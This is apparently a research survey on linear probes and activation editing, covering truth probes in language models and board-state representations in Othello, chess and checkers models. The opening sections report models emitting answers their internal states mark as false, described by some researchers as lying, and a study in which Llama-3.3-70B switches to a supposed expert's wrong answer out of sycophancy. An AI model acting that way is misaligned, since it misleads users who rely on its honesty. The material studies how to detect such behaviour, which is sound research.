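A model can assign high probability to a false sentence even when a probe of its internal states classifies it as false. For example, the earlier version of Marks and Tegmark's paper reports that LLaMA-13B's most likely next word after "China is not a country in" is "Asia". Researchers have sometimes called such mismatches lying, because the model seems to represent the truth but output something else.

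In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) examined how often that description fits. They tested GPT2-XL and GPT-J, both small and weak by later standards, on three sets of questions. They trained a linear probe to sort question–answer pairs into correct and incorrect, then compared the answer it preferred for each question with the answer the model rated more probable. In GPT-J, the probe's answers were correct more often than the model's, by 62.5% to 61.8% on yes-or-no questions from web searches, by 88.6% to 84.1% on science exams, and by 71.0% to 50.4% on a set of true and false claims.

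The probes' advantage came largely from better calibration, meaning that their confidence more closely matched how often they were right. In many mismatches, the model was confidently wrong and the probe was unsure. Other mismatches arose because the probe did better on some questions and the model's own output did better on others. Averaging the two beat the probe alone in four of six comparisons. It was rare for both to be confident and only the probe to be right, except on the true-or-false claims, where the probe also made many errors. The comparison favours the probe because it was trained on labelled examples and the model was not. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on labelled examples too, its answers beat the probe by 6.9 points on the science questions and 4.0 on the claims.

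Liu and colleagues read the final layer and found no substantial difference at other layers. This contrasts sharply with the curves for city statements, but their accuracies were so low that they had little room to vary between layers.

Bao and colleagues also took a probe trained only on input statements and applied it to answers that Llama-3.1-8B had generated itself. They sampled 20 answers per trivia question, and 55.3% of these were correct. The probe accepted about 80% of the answers, of which 64.1% were correct. So the model's representations of the truth of what it reads and the correctness of what it writes partly overlap, but a gain of about nine percentage points leaves much of the latter unexplained.

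The clearest later case of a mismatch comes from sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. Ying and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B science questions, recorded its answers, and asked again with a note from a supposed expert who preferred a particular option. The model switched to the expert's answer in 8.5% of cases. They paired each switch with a control in which the same expert preferred the model's original answer. A probe trained on these pairs separated them almost perfectly, so the model's states differ between the two cases. Probes trained on ordinary truth barely separated them. This held even when they kept only questions that the model had first answered correctly, so that every switched answer was wrong.

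The sycophancy probe may be detecting the expert's disagreement rather than dishonesty, because the expert disagreed with the model's first answer in every switched case and agreed with it in every control. Chat training seems to contribute to the failure of the ordinary truth probes. Probes trained on four of the truth types scored 0.74 on sycophantic answers in the base versions of the 70B and 8B Llama models, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions.

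## At which layers a game board can be read

A low score on a truth probe is hard to interpret, because the model may never have worked out the answer. Board games remove most of that doubt. A short program can compute what is on every square from the list of moves, so every probe has an exact label. The share of legal moves among a model's predictions also shows how well it has learned the game. The model receives only the moves, not the board or the rules.

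Most of this research uses OthelloGPT, a model that Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained for *Emergent World Representations*. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. The list of moves directly shows which squares are occupied but not who owns them, because a disc can change colour many times.

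OthelloGPT has 8 layers with 8 attention heads each, a residual stream of 512 numbers, and 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. The tokens start as random vectors, so the model has to learn even that C4 is next to B4. Li and colleagues trained it on 20 million games of random legal moves, which contain no strategy, so the best possible prediction gives every legal move the same probability. After training, the model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. Memorised games can't explain this, because a copy trained without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, still predicted an illegal move only 0.02% of the time.

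### The labels decide whether a linear probe finds the board

Li and colleagues trained their probes to label each square black, white or empty. Linear probes never got above 80% accuracy, and they got 71 to 73% on an untrained network, so training seemed to have added little. A probe with one nonlinear step reached 98.3%. They concluded that if the model represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form.

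Nanda and colleagues kept the linear probe but relabeled each disc as "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. The table gives the percentage of squares each probe classified correctly. The untrained baseline comes from Li and colleagues, and the other figures come from Nanda and colleagues.

| After layer | Mine/yours/empty, linear | Black/white/empty, linear | Black/white/empty, nonlinear | Untrained network, black/white/empty, linear |
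|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.9 | 74.8 | 88.6 | 73.3 |
| 2 | 94.8 | 74.9 | 93.3 | 72.9 |
| 3 | 97.2 | 75.0 | 96.3 | 72.4 |
| 4 | 98.3 | 75.0 | 97.5 | 72.0 |
| 5 | 99.0 | 74.9 | 98.3 | 71.7 |
| 6 | 99.4 | 74.8 | 98.7 | 71.5 |
| 7 | 99.6 | 74.4 | 98.3 | 71.3 |
| 8 | 99.5 | – | – | 71.1 |

In Nanda and colleagues' mine/yours row, the columns headed $x^0$ to $x^7$ are the outputs of layers 1 to 8, although in their notation $x^0$ is the state before the first layer. On that state, a probe that only had to tell empty squares from occupied ones scored 76.8%, so a probe that must also get the owner right could hardly score the 90.9% listed under $x^0$. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own model and probes, numbered the layers 1 to 8, and got almost the same series, from 90.8% to 99.5%.

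The black/white rows seem to start one step earlier. They begin at 62.2% and 63.4%, about what a probe would get by guessing the most likely colour for each square and move number (61.8%). The next value in the nonlinear row is 88.6%, close to the 88.7% that Li and colleagues report after layer 1. The table aligns the rows on that assumption. It omits Nanda and colleagues' own untrained baseline of 34 to 37%, which is oddly low, since always answering "empty" would be right about 53% of the time.

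The new labels help because a disc's colour is an XOR of whose disc it is and whose turn it is. A disc is black if it is "mine" and Black is to move, or if it is "yours" and White is to move. A linear probe cannot read colour unless the network has already computed the XOR. The black/white scores fit this explanation, since a probe that identified the empty squares and guessed the colour of the rest would get about 76%, close to the 75% in the table.

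With a threshold of 98% accuracy, the board can first be read at layer 4 with the mine/yours probe and at layer 5 with the nonlinear black/white probe, while the linear black/white probe never reaches the threshold. The labels also affect how well the board seems to persist. In Li and colleagues' results, the nonlinear probe's accuracy fell from 98.3% after layer 7 to 95.4% after layer 8, as if the board were fading just before the output, but the mine/yours probe's accuracy barely drops. Nanda and colleagues also found that the mine/yours probes from different layers point in similar directions, so the later layers seem to keep the board in the same form as the earlier ones.

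If errors fell independently on the 64 squares, the 99.0% accuracy after layer 5 would produce a fully correct board only 53% of the time, and the 99.6% accuracy after layer 7 would do so 77% of the time. Errors probably cluster in difficult positions, which would make fully correct boards more common at both layers.

To test whether the model uses these directions, Nanda and colleagues added them to the residual stream at every layer. In each of 1,000 positions, they changed one square and compared the model's top $N$ predictions with the $N$ moves that would be legal on the changed board, counting missing and wrongly included moves as errors. Without an edit, the model made 2.72 errors on average because it still predicted moves for the real board. Edits that changed a disc's owner reduced the average to 0.10, slightly better than the more elaborate edits Li and colleagues had made with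 their nonlinear probe. Edits that emptied a square reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02. The model's predictions therefore depend on the board directions, but editing every layer can't show which layers read them.

The same information could have been present along other directions. Singh, Wen and colleagues checked this in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) by deleting the probe's directions from the state after layer 6 and training a new probe on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, no better than guessing randomly among the three labels. The model therefore holds only one linearly readable copy of the board, at least at that depth.

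### How the layers build the board

The easiest part of the board is which squares are empty. Each token names a square, and a square that a player has used never becomes empty again, so the model only has to collect the earlier moves. Attention can do this by itself. When head $h$ copies information from a position with move $m$, it adds a multiple of

$$\text{PLAYED}_h(m) = E[m]\,W_V^h\,W_O^h$$

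to the current position, where $E[m]$ is the token's embedding and $W_V^h$ and $W_O^h$ are the head's learned matrices. Nanda and colleagues compared these vectors in the first layer with the probe's direction for "this square is empty". The average cosine over the 60 squares was −0.86, so what the heads write is close to the opposite of "empty". A probe for empty squares scored 76.8% before the first attention step and 98.9% after it, before the first MLP had done anything.

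To determine who owns each disc, the model first needs to separate the two players' moves. Some heads attend only to moves by the player about to move, and others only to the opponent's, so their attention alternates along the list. Such a head picks out one player's discs whichever colour that player has, which gives the mine/yours coding with almost no extra computation. Hazineh and colleagues report that these heads make up about 62% of the heads in layer 1, nearly all of them in layers 3 and 4, 87% in layers 5 and 6, and only about a quarter in the last two layers. They therefore become much less common at the depth where the board probe stops improving.

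The player who placed a disc is only a first guess at its current owner, because later moves may have flipped it. A program would update the board after every move. OthelloGPT cannot do this through a whole game, because each layer can use the states of earlier positions only from the layer below. If each update took one layer, a 60-move game would need 60 layers, and the model has 8. It must therefore work out much of the board in parallel.

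The model also represents which discs the latest move turned over. Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes for this and scored them with F1, which combines the share of flipped discs a probe finds with the share of its positive answers that are right. F1 suits this task because most squares don't flip on any given move. The score rose from 74.8% at the first depth they probed to 97.1% at the sixth, then fell slightly to 96.3% at the eighth. They also edited the feature by picking a disc that the latest move had flipped in each position and subtracting its "flipped" direction. The average number of errors, measured against the board with that disc unflipped, fell from 1.69 to 0.49. This effect is weaker than that of editing the board directly, but it is clear enough to show that the model uses the feature.

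Some of the flipping seems to rely on many small local rules. Singh and colleagues describe a neuron from earlier work, in the MLP of layer 2, that responds when a player has just played A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied. It shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs", because the player who just moved is the opponent of the player who moves next. Such a rule needs only the latest move and a few occupied squares, which are available after layer 1. It will sometimes be wrong because it doesn't check who owned those squares, and later layers have to correct it. This gradual correction would explain why probe accuracy climbs over several layers instead of jumping at one.

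Du and colleagues found features in layers 2 to 4 for what they call stability, meaning that a disc can no longer flip. They concede that these may be a combination of features for corners and edges. Discs in corners can't flip, and neither can edge discs next to other safe discs. A square's position on the board never changes, so a feature for it could well form early.

### From the board to legal moves

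If the model uses the board to find legal moves, some layers must read the board after earlier layers have computed it. Singh and colleagues looked for neurons that do this by fitting a small decision tree to every MLP neuron. Each tree is at most four questions deep and predicts the neuron's activation from the contents of the squares, the latest move and the discs it flipped. A tree that fits well describes the neuron with a readable rule, such as "active when C0 is empty, D1 is theirs and E2 is mine", the pattern that makes C0 a legal move along a diagonal.

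The neurons that fit such rules best are mostly in layers 6 and 7 of 8, which Singh and colleagues number 5 and 6. In layer 6, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Replacing these neurons with their trees' predictions left the model's legal-move accuracy high, but removing them reduced that accuracy sharply, especially in layers 6 and 7.

Singh and colleagues also tested individual rules. For each square, they chose two patterns that make it a legal move, such as one along a diagonal and one along a row, and switched off the neurons that respond to one of them. For the 48 squares outside the central 4 × 4 block, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the positions where only that pattern applied, compared with 0.76% of the positions where only the other pattern applied. So the neurons do roughly what their trees describe.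 But in most positions the move kept a good part of its probability, so other parts of the model must contribute, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge.

The model's early predictions point to the same layers. Nanda and colleagues applied the unembedding to the state after each layer, as the logit lens does, and measured how often the top predicted move was illegal.

| After layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
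|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top move illegal (%) | 21.5 | 15.2 | 11.2 | 7.9 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Each of layers 2 to 5 removes about 25 to 40% of the remaining errors, while layers 6, 7 and 8 each remove around 70% or more. This increase comes just after the board probe has reached 99% and just where the rule neurons become common. That gives a fairly concrete reason for the board to be readable before the end in this model, because the layers that apply the rules of the game need it as input. Computing the board and applying the rules overlap, though, since the board probe still improves from 99.0% to 99.6% between layers 5 and 7, when the rule neurons are already active.

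Linear probes can also detect whether a move already made was legal. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) took randomly generated legal games, replaced one move with an illegal one and trained probes on the model's state at that move. The probes separated legal from illegal moves with an AUROC of 0.94. A second probe, trained to also identify which rule was broken, was right 77.6% of the time. It did worst on discs placed on occupied squares, although occupancy is the first feature to become readable in the model. This may be because the probe reads the state after the move, when the square counts as occupied whether or not the move was legal.

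These results are weak evidence of where legality arises, since Cao and colleagues read only the output of layer 6. They chose that layer because their board probe scored almost the same from there on, at 99.40, 99.48 and 99.43% for the last three layers. A legality feature is still surprising, because OthelloGPT was trained only on legal games and never had an illegal move to detect. The probes may be picking up a side effect, such as an unusual state produced by a move that doesn't fit the board.

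### Legal moves that are ready before the board

In the first half of the game, the board can be read at an earlier layer than the legal moves, but in the second half this order sometimes reverses. For each position, Nanda and colleagues found the first layer at which their probes got all 64 squares right, and the first layer at which the unembedding ranked every legal move above every illegal one. The reversals began at about move 30 and became more common as the game went on.

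The comparison judges the board reading somewhat too strictly, because one wrong square in a far corner counts as a failure even if no legal move depends on it. Nanda and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with two looser standards, one requiring only 90% of the squares to be right and the other requiring only the squares that make the legal moves possible. They saw a similar trend under both.

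Their explanation is that the end of the game allows a shortcut. As the board fills up, an empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move. OthelloGPT has located the empty squares by the middle of layer 1, so it could then mostly predict the legal moves by listing those squares, perhaps with a check on which discs surround each one, without needing the full board state.

But the model still uses the board late in the game. When Nanda and colleagues repeated their edits in positions after move 30, the average number of errors still fell from 1.99 to 0.11. They suggest that the model contains several circuits for finding legal moves, or that it makes a guess that takes little computation in the early layers and refines it with the board later. The results are consistent with both ideas, but they are evidence against the stronger claim that the late-game predictions ignore the board.

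Board probes also become less accurate near the end of the game, and Nanda and colleagues could not tell whether the shortcut is a cause or a result of this. The shortcut may make an exact board largely unnecessary, or the model may rely on the shortcut because an exact board is too hard to compute after 50 moves. The shortcut is not perfect. Cao and colleagues let OthelloGPT play 1,000 games by sampling from its own predictions, and 115 of them contained an illegal move. Illegal moves became more likely as the games went on.

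### Chess models with 8 and 16 layers

OthelloGPT was trained on randomly generated games. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) asked whether a model trained on real games would also form a representation of the board. He trained two models on 16 million games from the chess site Lichess. One has 8 layers and 25 million parameters, the other has 16 layers and 50 million, and both have a residual stream of 512 numbers. They read games one character at a time in the usual notation (1.e4 e5 2.Nf3) and predict the next character.

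The two models made legal moves 99.6% and 99.8% of the time. They scored 46% and 64% against the chess program Stockfish at its weakest setting, which plays at about 1,300 on the standard Elo rating scale. By the tenth turn, all 100 sampled games no longer matched any game in the training data.

Probing for a chess board is harder than probing for an Othello board, because each chess square can be empty or hold any of 12 kinds of piece. Karvonen used these 13 classes and the mine/yours coding, with separate probes for White's and Black's moves. He trained the probes on 10,000 games and tested them on another 10,000. The best probe classified 99.1% of squares correctly in the 8-layer model and 99.6% in the 16-layer one. On untrained networks, the best probes scored 75.0% and 74.7%.

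The baseline is high partly because most squares are empty and many pieces never leave their starting squares, which makes those squares easy to predict. The F1 scores for single kinds of piece show the gap better. For the player's own bishops, F1 was 0.994 in the 8-layer model and 0.489 in the untrained one. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models* (2024) excluded both empty squares and pieces on their starting squares, since a probe can guess the latter from how long the game has lasted. With these excluded, a linear probe's F1 dropped only from 0.99 to 0.98.

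That paper also found that a linear probe can recover very little information about the board from the chess model's first layer, whereas OthelloGPT's first layer already gives 90.9%. The notation probably accounts for much of this difference. An Othello move is one token that names one square, while the chess move "Nf3" is three characters that give the knight's destination but not its starting square. To work out which square has just become empty, the model must already have tracked the knight. *Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations* (Mei, 2025) proposed an algorithm by which a GPT-2-style chess model computes its board representation.

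Karvonen confirmed with edits that his models use the board. In 5,000 positions, he found the piece the model was about to move, such as a pawn on C2, and subtracted the probe's direction for "my pawn on C2" from the residual stream at several layers. The text of the game stayed the same. He then sampled five moves and checked whether they were legal on a board without that pawn.

| Model | Legal on the altered board, no edit | Legal on the altered board, edited | Legal on the real board, edited |
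|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers | 41.0% | 90.4% | 81.8% |
| 16 layers | 40.5% | 92.0% | 85.4% |

Without the edit, the model often tried to move the missing pawn. The edited models may have made illegal moves partly because the method is imprecise. In one example, deleting the C2 pawn also made the other pawns less distinct in the probe's output. When Karvonen searched for the best edit strength for each position, the share of legal moves rose to about 98%.

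### Why the deeper model takes longer

In the 8-layer model, the board probe was most accurate at layer 6. The 16-layer model, trained on the same games, did not reach similar accuracy until layer 12. (These numbers may be one too low, because Karvonen counts from 0 in at least one place, where he describes an edit to the fifth of eight layers as an edit to layer 4.) Since the 8-layer model shows that about six layers are enough for a good board, the 16-layer model does not seem to compute the board as early as it can, although Karvonen notes that doing so and spending the remaining layers choosing a move would seem the most efficient approach.

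This is good evidence against the idea that models form the board as early as possible. Training scores a model only on its output, so a board that is ready at layer 12 works as well as one that is ready at layer 6, provided enough layers remain to use it. The deeper model has four layers left after layer 12, which is more than the smaller model has after layer 6. The deeper model also ends up with a more accurate board, with errors on 0.4% of squares instead of 0.9%, so some of the extra layers may be improving accuracy. That can't be the whole explanation, because at layer 6 the deeper model's board is still less accurate than the smaller model's.

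Boards may not always form at a fixed fraction of a model's depth. Karvonen trained only one model of each size, and the results for Othello differ. Hazineh and colleagues trained Othello models with between 1 and 8 layers and found that accuracy at a given layer was about the same however many layers came after it. The two results may be compatible. Copying the list of moves to the current position takes one layer in a model of any depth, while resolving captures and piece movements is slower and could spread across however many layers the model has. An Othello model with 16 layers would be a useful test.

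Probes have read the board less accurately in a third game, checkers. In *CheckersGPT*, Joshi, Sharma and Modi (2024) trained two 8-layer models, one on 22,607 human games and one on 16 million random ones. Probes on the 32 squares in use peaked at 86.6% and 87.2% accuracy, about 11 points above an untrained network. The model trained on random games rarely completed a legal game, yet its board was as readable as the other's, so a readable board does not guarantee good play. Joshi and colleagues did not edit the models' internal boards, and it remains open whether either model uses its board.

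OthelloGPT's representation of the board is also weaker when the model is trained on human games. Li and colleagues trained a version on about 140,000 championship games, and 5.17% of its top predictions were illegal moves. Their nonlinear black/white probe was most accurate on this version at layer 4, at 90.6%, and its accuracy fell to 87.6% by layer 8. Cao and colleagues cite a 2024 finding that this version can predict a move as legal after one opening but not after another that leads to the same board. Karvonen suspected that the small dataset caused the weakness, so he used roughly 120 times as many games for chess.

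| Model | Layer with the best board probe | Accuracy there | Best accuracy, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, random games | 7 of 8 | 99.6% | 73.3% |
| Othello, championship games (nonlinear, black/white) | 4 of 8 | 90.6% | 74.6% |
| Chess, 8 layers | 6 of 8 | 99.1% | 75.0% |
| Chess, 16 layers | about 12 of 16 | 99.6% | 74.7% |
| Checkers, human games | 7 of 8 | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Checkers, random games | 6 of 8 | 87.2% | 75.7% |

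The layers at which accuracy peaks are more informative than the accuracies themselves, which are not comparable between games because the games differ in their classes and in how many squares are easy to guess. Only the championship model, one of the weaker models, peaks in the middle of the stack. In the others, the board is most readable at least three-quarters of the way up, but before the last layer. The board is therefore a middle-layer feature only in the loose sense that it peaks before the output. In the two checkers models, accuracy at the last layer is below its peak by 1.8 points in one and 3.7 in the other.

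### Player skill peaks at the last layer

In the same chess models, the players' skill keeps getting easier to read up to the final layer. A model that can estimate how strong the players are will predict their moves better. Karvonen trained probes to tell whether White's rating was below 1,550 or above 2,050, using positions between turns 25 and 35. Accuracy peaked at the final layer in both models, reaching 88.6% in the 8-layer model and 90.5% in the 16-layer one, compared with about 70% for probes on untrained networks.

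Karvonen hypothesizes that the models estimate skill in parallel with the board and a range of possible moves, and that the skill estimate influences which of these moves the model selects at the end. The difference in depth would then depend on when each feature is needed. Working out the possible moves requires the board but not the player's skill, because the rules are the same for strong and weak players.

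The model's estimate of the players' skill influences its choice of move. Karvonen averaged the models' internal states over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak ones, and took the difference as a skill direction. Subtracting this direction from the 16-layer model's states cut the model's score against Stockfish from 69.6% to 11.9%. Adding it raised the score only slightly in normal games, to 72.3%, but from 16.7% to 43.2% in games that began with 20 random moves. Random openings resemble weak play, and the skill probe classified 99.4% of these games as low-skill, so the model had apparently been predicting bad moves to match.

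The evidence for the late peak in skill-probe accuracy is weaker than the evidence for the effect of the edits. Skill probes on the untrained networks also became more accurate with depth, which Karvonen calls peculiar and does not explain. Some of the rise towards the last layer may therefore come from the architecture rather than from what the model has learned about players.

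## Editing a feature at different depths

A probe can show that the board is readable after layer 7 of 8, but not whether layer 8 uses it. Editing the model's internal state during a run can test this. Nanda and colleagues edited every layer of OthelloGPT at once, and Karvonen edited several layers of his chess models together, so their results show that the models use the board but not which layers use it. Making the same edit at one depth at a time helps find the layers that use the feature.

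### How later layers respond to an edit

Suppose the edit adds a vector $\delta$ to the residual stream at the last position, after layer $l$ of $L$. This vector stays in the running sum all the way to the top. Leaving aside the rescaling before the unembedding $W_U$, the scores for the next token change by

$$\Delta\text{scores} = W_U\left(\delta + \sum_{k=l+1}^{L} \Delta f_k\right)$$

where $\Delta f_k$ is the change that the edit causes in the output of layer $k$. The part $W_U\delta$ is the edit's direct effect. For a feature such as "the disc on C4 is mine", there is no reason for this part to favour the right moves, because finding out which moves have become legal takes more computation. That computation has to come from the $\Delta f_k$.

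An edit after the last layer should fail, however well a probe can read the feature, because there are no $\Delta f_k$ left. An early edit leaves many layers to respond, but it can fail because the model has not yet computed the feature. Later layers then compute it from the unedited input and write the original value back, so some $\Delta f_k$ roughly cancels $\delta$. Researchers call this self-repair. In the simplest case, an edit that works after layer 5 but not after layer 6 suggests that layer 6 reads the feature.

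### A flipped disc that flips back

Li and colleagues saw self-repair in their original edits of OthelloGPT. Instead of adding a fixed direction, they changed the state $x$ at the latest move by gradient descent until their nonlinear probe read the board they wanted:

$$x' = x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p_\theta(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

Here $B'$ is the altered board, $p_\theta(x)$ is the probe's output, $\mathcal{L}$ is the probe's loss and $\alpha$ is the step size. The update changes only the hidden state, not the probe's weights.

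In one example, they flipped the disc on C4 after layer 5. The probe detected the new colour there, but the old colour again after layer 6. They had edited only the latest position, so the states at earlier moves still reflected the original game, and attention in layer 6 could bring that information back. When they repeated the edit at the following layers, the model stopped restoring the old colour.

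In their main experiment, they therefore edited a starting layer and every layer after it. Starting at layer 4 worked best, though an appendix gives layer 5, so the exact layer is uncertain. The average number of errors per position fell from 2.68 to 0.12 across 1,000 positions that legal play can reach, and from 2.59 to 0.06 across 1,000 that it can't. According to Li and colleagues, starting earlier disturbs layers that don't yet represent the board reliably. When the edit starts very late, the probe shows that the board representation has changed, but the model has too little computation left to adapt its predictions.

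We would expect this pattern from the equation, but the experiment changes both the starting layer and the number of edits. Starting at layer 4 means five edits and starting at layer 8 means one, so late starts may do worse partly because they involve fewer edits.

### Edits to one layer at a time

Hazineh and colleagues avoided this problem by editing only one layer in each run. They took an unfinished game with two possible next moves, A and B, and ran the model on the game with B added. After one layer, they used an approximate inverse of their linear probe to change the model's internal state so that it encoded the board after A. They then compared the model's next-move scores with those from an unedited run on the game with A added. They did this for every layer and a range of game lengths, averaging over 50 games.

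The edits worked mostly in the middle layers and early in the game. They had no visible effect in the last two layers, although the probe scored 99.5% there. This agrees well with what Singh and colleagues found. The neurons they identified as turning the board into legal moves lie mostly in layers 6 and 7, so an edit to the output of layer 7 comes too late to affect them.

Li and colleagues found that the next layer undid their one-layer edit. This one-layer edit worked, probably because games A and B differ only in the latest move. Every earlier position has exactly the same state in both runs, so attention carries nothing forward from those positions that contradicts the new board. A disc flipped on C4 conflicts with the whole recorded game.

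Hazineh and colleagues suggest that edits have a weak effect late in the game because the model may rely on surface statistics once few moves remain. But Nanda and colleagues' edits still worked after move 30 when applied to every layer, so an edit's failure at a single layer doesn't show that the model has stopped using the board state.

Hazineh and colleagues also edited smaller models. A one-layer model played legal moves about 95% of the time, and the board state could be read linearly from its activations. Editing that board state had no effect, so Hazineh and colleagues concluded that the model does not use it. That model is a poor test because it has no later layer that could use the edit. A model with four layers and one attention head per layer gave similar results to the full model.

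### Reading and editing a 12-layer chess model

Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) made the most detailed comparison of probes and edits in a game model, in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*. They trained a 12-layer model on 94 million chess games from Lichess, with each move written as two tokens, the starting square and the destination. They probed for the piece and its colour on every square and then, like Karvonen, subtracted the direction for the piece the model was most likely to move.

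They measured success by the share of the model's probability that went to legal moves on a board without the piece. This share was already 41.0% with no edit, because the model gave about 60% of its probability to moving that piece and the rest to other moves. The edit raised the share to 88.8%. Disturbance alone can't explain the effect, because a random vector of the same length left the model's top prediction unchanged in 98.75% of cases, compared with only 0.05% for the probe's direction.

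The comparison by layer appears only in the January preprint of *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (2026), not in the peer-reviewed version from March.

| After layer | Probe accuracy (%) | Effect of edits |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 78 | Very little |
| 1 | 82 | Very little |
| 2 | 85 | Slight |
| 3 | 90 | Strong |
| 4 | 92 | Strong |
| 5 | 93 | Strong |
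| 6 | 95 | Strong |
| 7 | 95 | Strong |
| 8 | 95 | Weaker |
| 9 | 94 | Weaker |
| 10 | 93 | Weaker |
| 11 | 93 | Weaker |
| 12 | 94 | Weaker |

The probe is most accurate at layers 7 and 8, while edits work best at layers 3 to 7. These ranges differ only moderately, since both include layer 7. But edits at layer 3 work better than edits at layers 8 to 12, even though probe accuracy is lower at layer 3 than at any later layer. The preprint gives the same explanation as Li and colleagues, that early edits come before the model has encoded the information and late edits come after it has used it. The preprint recommends editing at the layer where the model first establishes the feature, but the results don't support such a precise recommendation, because edits remain strong for several layers after that point.

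Another reason for caution is that the preprint's results by layer don't seem to match its overall figures. The preprint describes both as coming from the same edits, with the results by layer sorted by depth. But if edits to the embedding and layer 1 do very little, the top prediction should have stayed the same in far more than 0.05% of all cases. The overall figures probably come from edits to several layers at once, or leave out the early layers.

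The board position still affects the model's states at depths where edits have less effect. Davis and colleagues compared games that reach the same position by different moves. The model's states were more similar for these games than for unrelated games, with cosine similarity higher by 0.29 after layer 3, 0.54 after layer 7 and 0.70 after layer 12. Some of the similarity in late layers may reflect the output, because the model should make much the same predictions from the same position.

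Davis and colleagues also tried to improve the edits with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a state as a few active features from a large dictionary. They trained one for each layer, with 12,288 features for a residual stream of 768 numbers, and derived edit directions from it in two ways. Both kinds of edit left about 41% of the probability on legal moves. The paper's summary contrasts this with 88% for linear-probe edits, but the model also scores 41% with no edit, so the autoencoder edits achieved almost nothing. The autoencoders were also less accurate than the linear probes for reading the board, reaching at best 88%, at layer 10, against 95%.

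Davis and colleagues blame the training objective, which rewards the autoencoder for reconstructing the state but not for separating chess concepts. Sparsity may also have contributed. On average, only about 14 features were active at a time, which is few for a board with up to 32 pieces, so a less sparse autoencoder might do better.

### Games that share a board in different coordinates

So far each model has had one game to represent. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained 8-layer models on pairs of Othello-like games, with 20 million games of each kind. They combined ordinary Othello, which they call Classic, with three variants:

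- In Iago, the rules are the same but the tokens for the squares are scrambled.
- In NoMidFlip, a move flips only the two outermost trapped discs.
- In DelFlank, trapped discs disappear from the board, and a move is legal if it is next to one of the player's own discs.

The model trained on Classic and Iago represents both boards in the same way, but in different coordinates. The probe directions for the two games had an average cosine of 0.03, no higher than for random directions. After a rotation that best aligned the two sets, it was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for shuffled directions given the same treatment. Chawla and colleagues then looked for one rotation that would convert the entire residual stream. If the rows of $A$ are states from Classic games and the rows of $B$ are states from the same games written in Iago's tokens, the rotation is

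$$\Omega = \arg\min_{R^\top R = I} \lVert AR - B \rVert^2$$

They pooled states from all layers and positions, so a single $512 \times 512$ matrix had to work for all of them. A matrix with $R^\top R = I$ preserves all lengths and angles, so it can change the coordinates that represent the board but can't compute anything new about it.

To test the rotation, they gave the model a Classic game, rotated the model's state after one layer and checked whether it predicted the corresponding Iago moves. Their score is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for giving all moves the same probability. Without the rotation, the score was −2.9, because the model was confidently predicting moves in the wrong tokens. With the rotation after any of layers 1 to 7, the score was close to 1 throughout the game. With the rotation after layer 8, it started high and fell as the game went on.

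Chawla and colleagues attribute the difference to how many layers remain after the edit. After an edit at layers 1 to 7, the remaining layers can continue in Iago's coordinates. After layer 8 only the unembedding is left, so the rotation only translates the output. Translating tokens is enough near the start of a game, but later the state contains more structure that the model computed in Classic coordinates, which a rotation at the end can't correct. This explanation is incomplete, because the model also computed the state after layer 7 in Classic coordinates, and the rotation worked there with only one layer remaining. Chawla and colleagues also suggest that the late states are more specialised, so a rotation fitted to all layers together fits them less well. Fitting a separate rotation to layer 8 would show how much of the failure comes from this poorer fit.

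The models trained on different rules provide a cleaner example of a feature that stays readable after edits stop working. Many sequences of moves are legal in both Classic and NoMidFlip but lead to different boards, so the model has to estimate which game it is seeing. Probes can read this estimate with about 90% accuracy from layer 5 to layer 8. When Chawla and colleagues added a direction that favours NoMidFlip at layer 5, the share of NoMidFlip moves clearly increased, but adding it at layers 1 to 4 or 6 to 8 had little effect. They traced the estimate to the MLP of layer 4 and a single attention head in layer 5, which passes it on to that layer's MLP. Before editing, Classic's share of the probability on moves legal in only one of the games was 0.48. Editing the whole path raised this share to 0.68 or lowered it to 0.01, depending on the direction of the edit.

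For Classic and DelFlank, the same kind of edit worked at layers 2 and 3 but had essentially no effect at layer 5. A random DelFlank game is almost never still legal in Classic after 12 moves, so a sequence legal in both games almost certainly comes from Classic, and the model seems to treat it as Classic early on. An edit at layer 2 raised the accuracy of a DelFlank board probe at layer 5 from 67.1% to 77.4%, so the later layers rebuilt part of the DelFlank board that the model would otherwise have left out. The best editing depth thus differed between two versions of the same question in models of the same size, but Chawla and colleagues trained each model only once, so the exact layers might change with another run.

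### Steering language models towards true answers

Researchers usually call this kind of edit to a language model "steering". An early example is inference-time intervention, a method from 2023. *CircuitSteer* (2026) describes it as using linear probes across attention heads to make a model's answers more truthful. Using a probe to choose where to edit assumes that a feature is easiest to change where it is easiest to read. Later work has tested this assumption directly, with mixed results.

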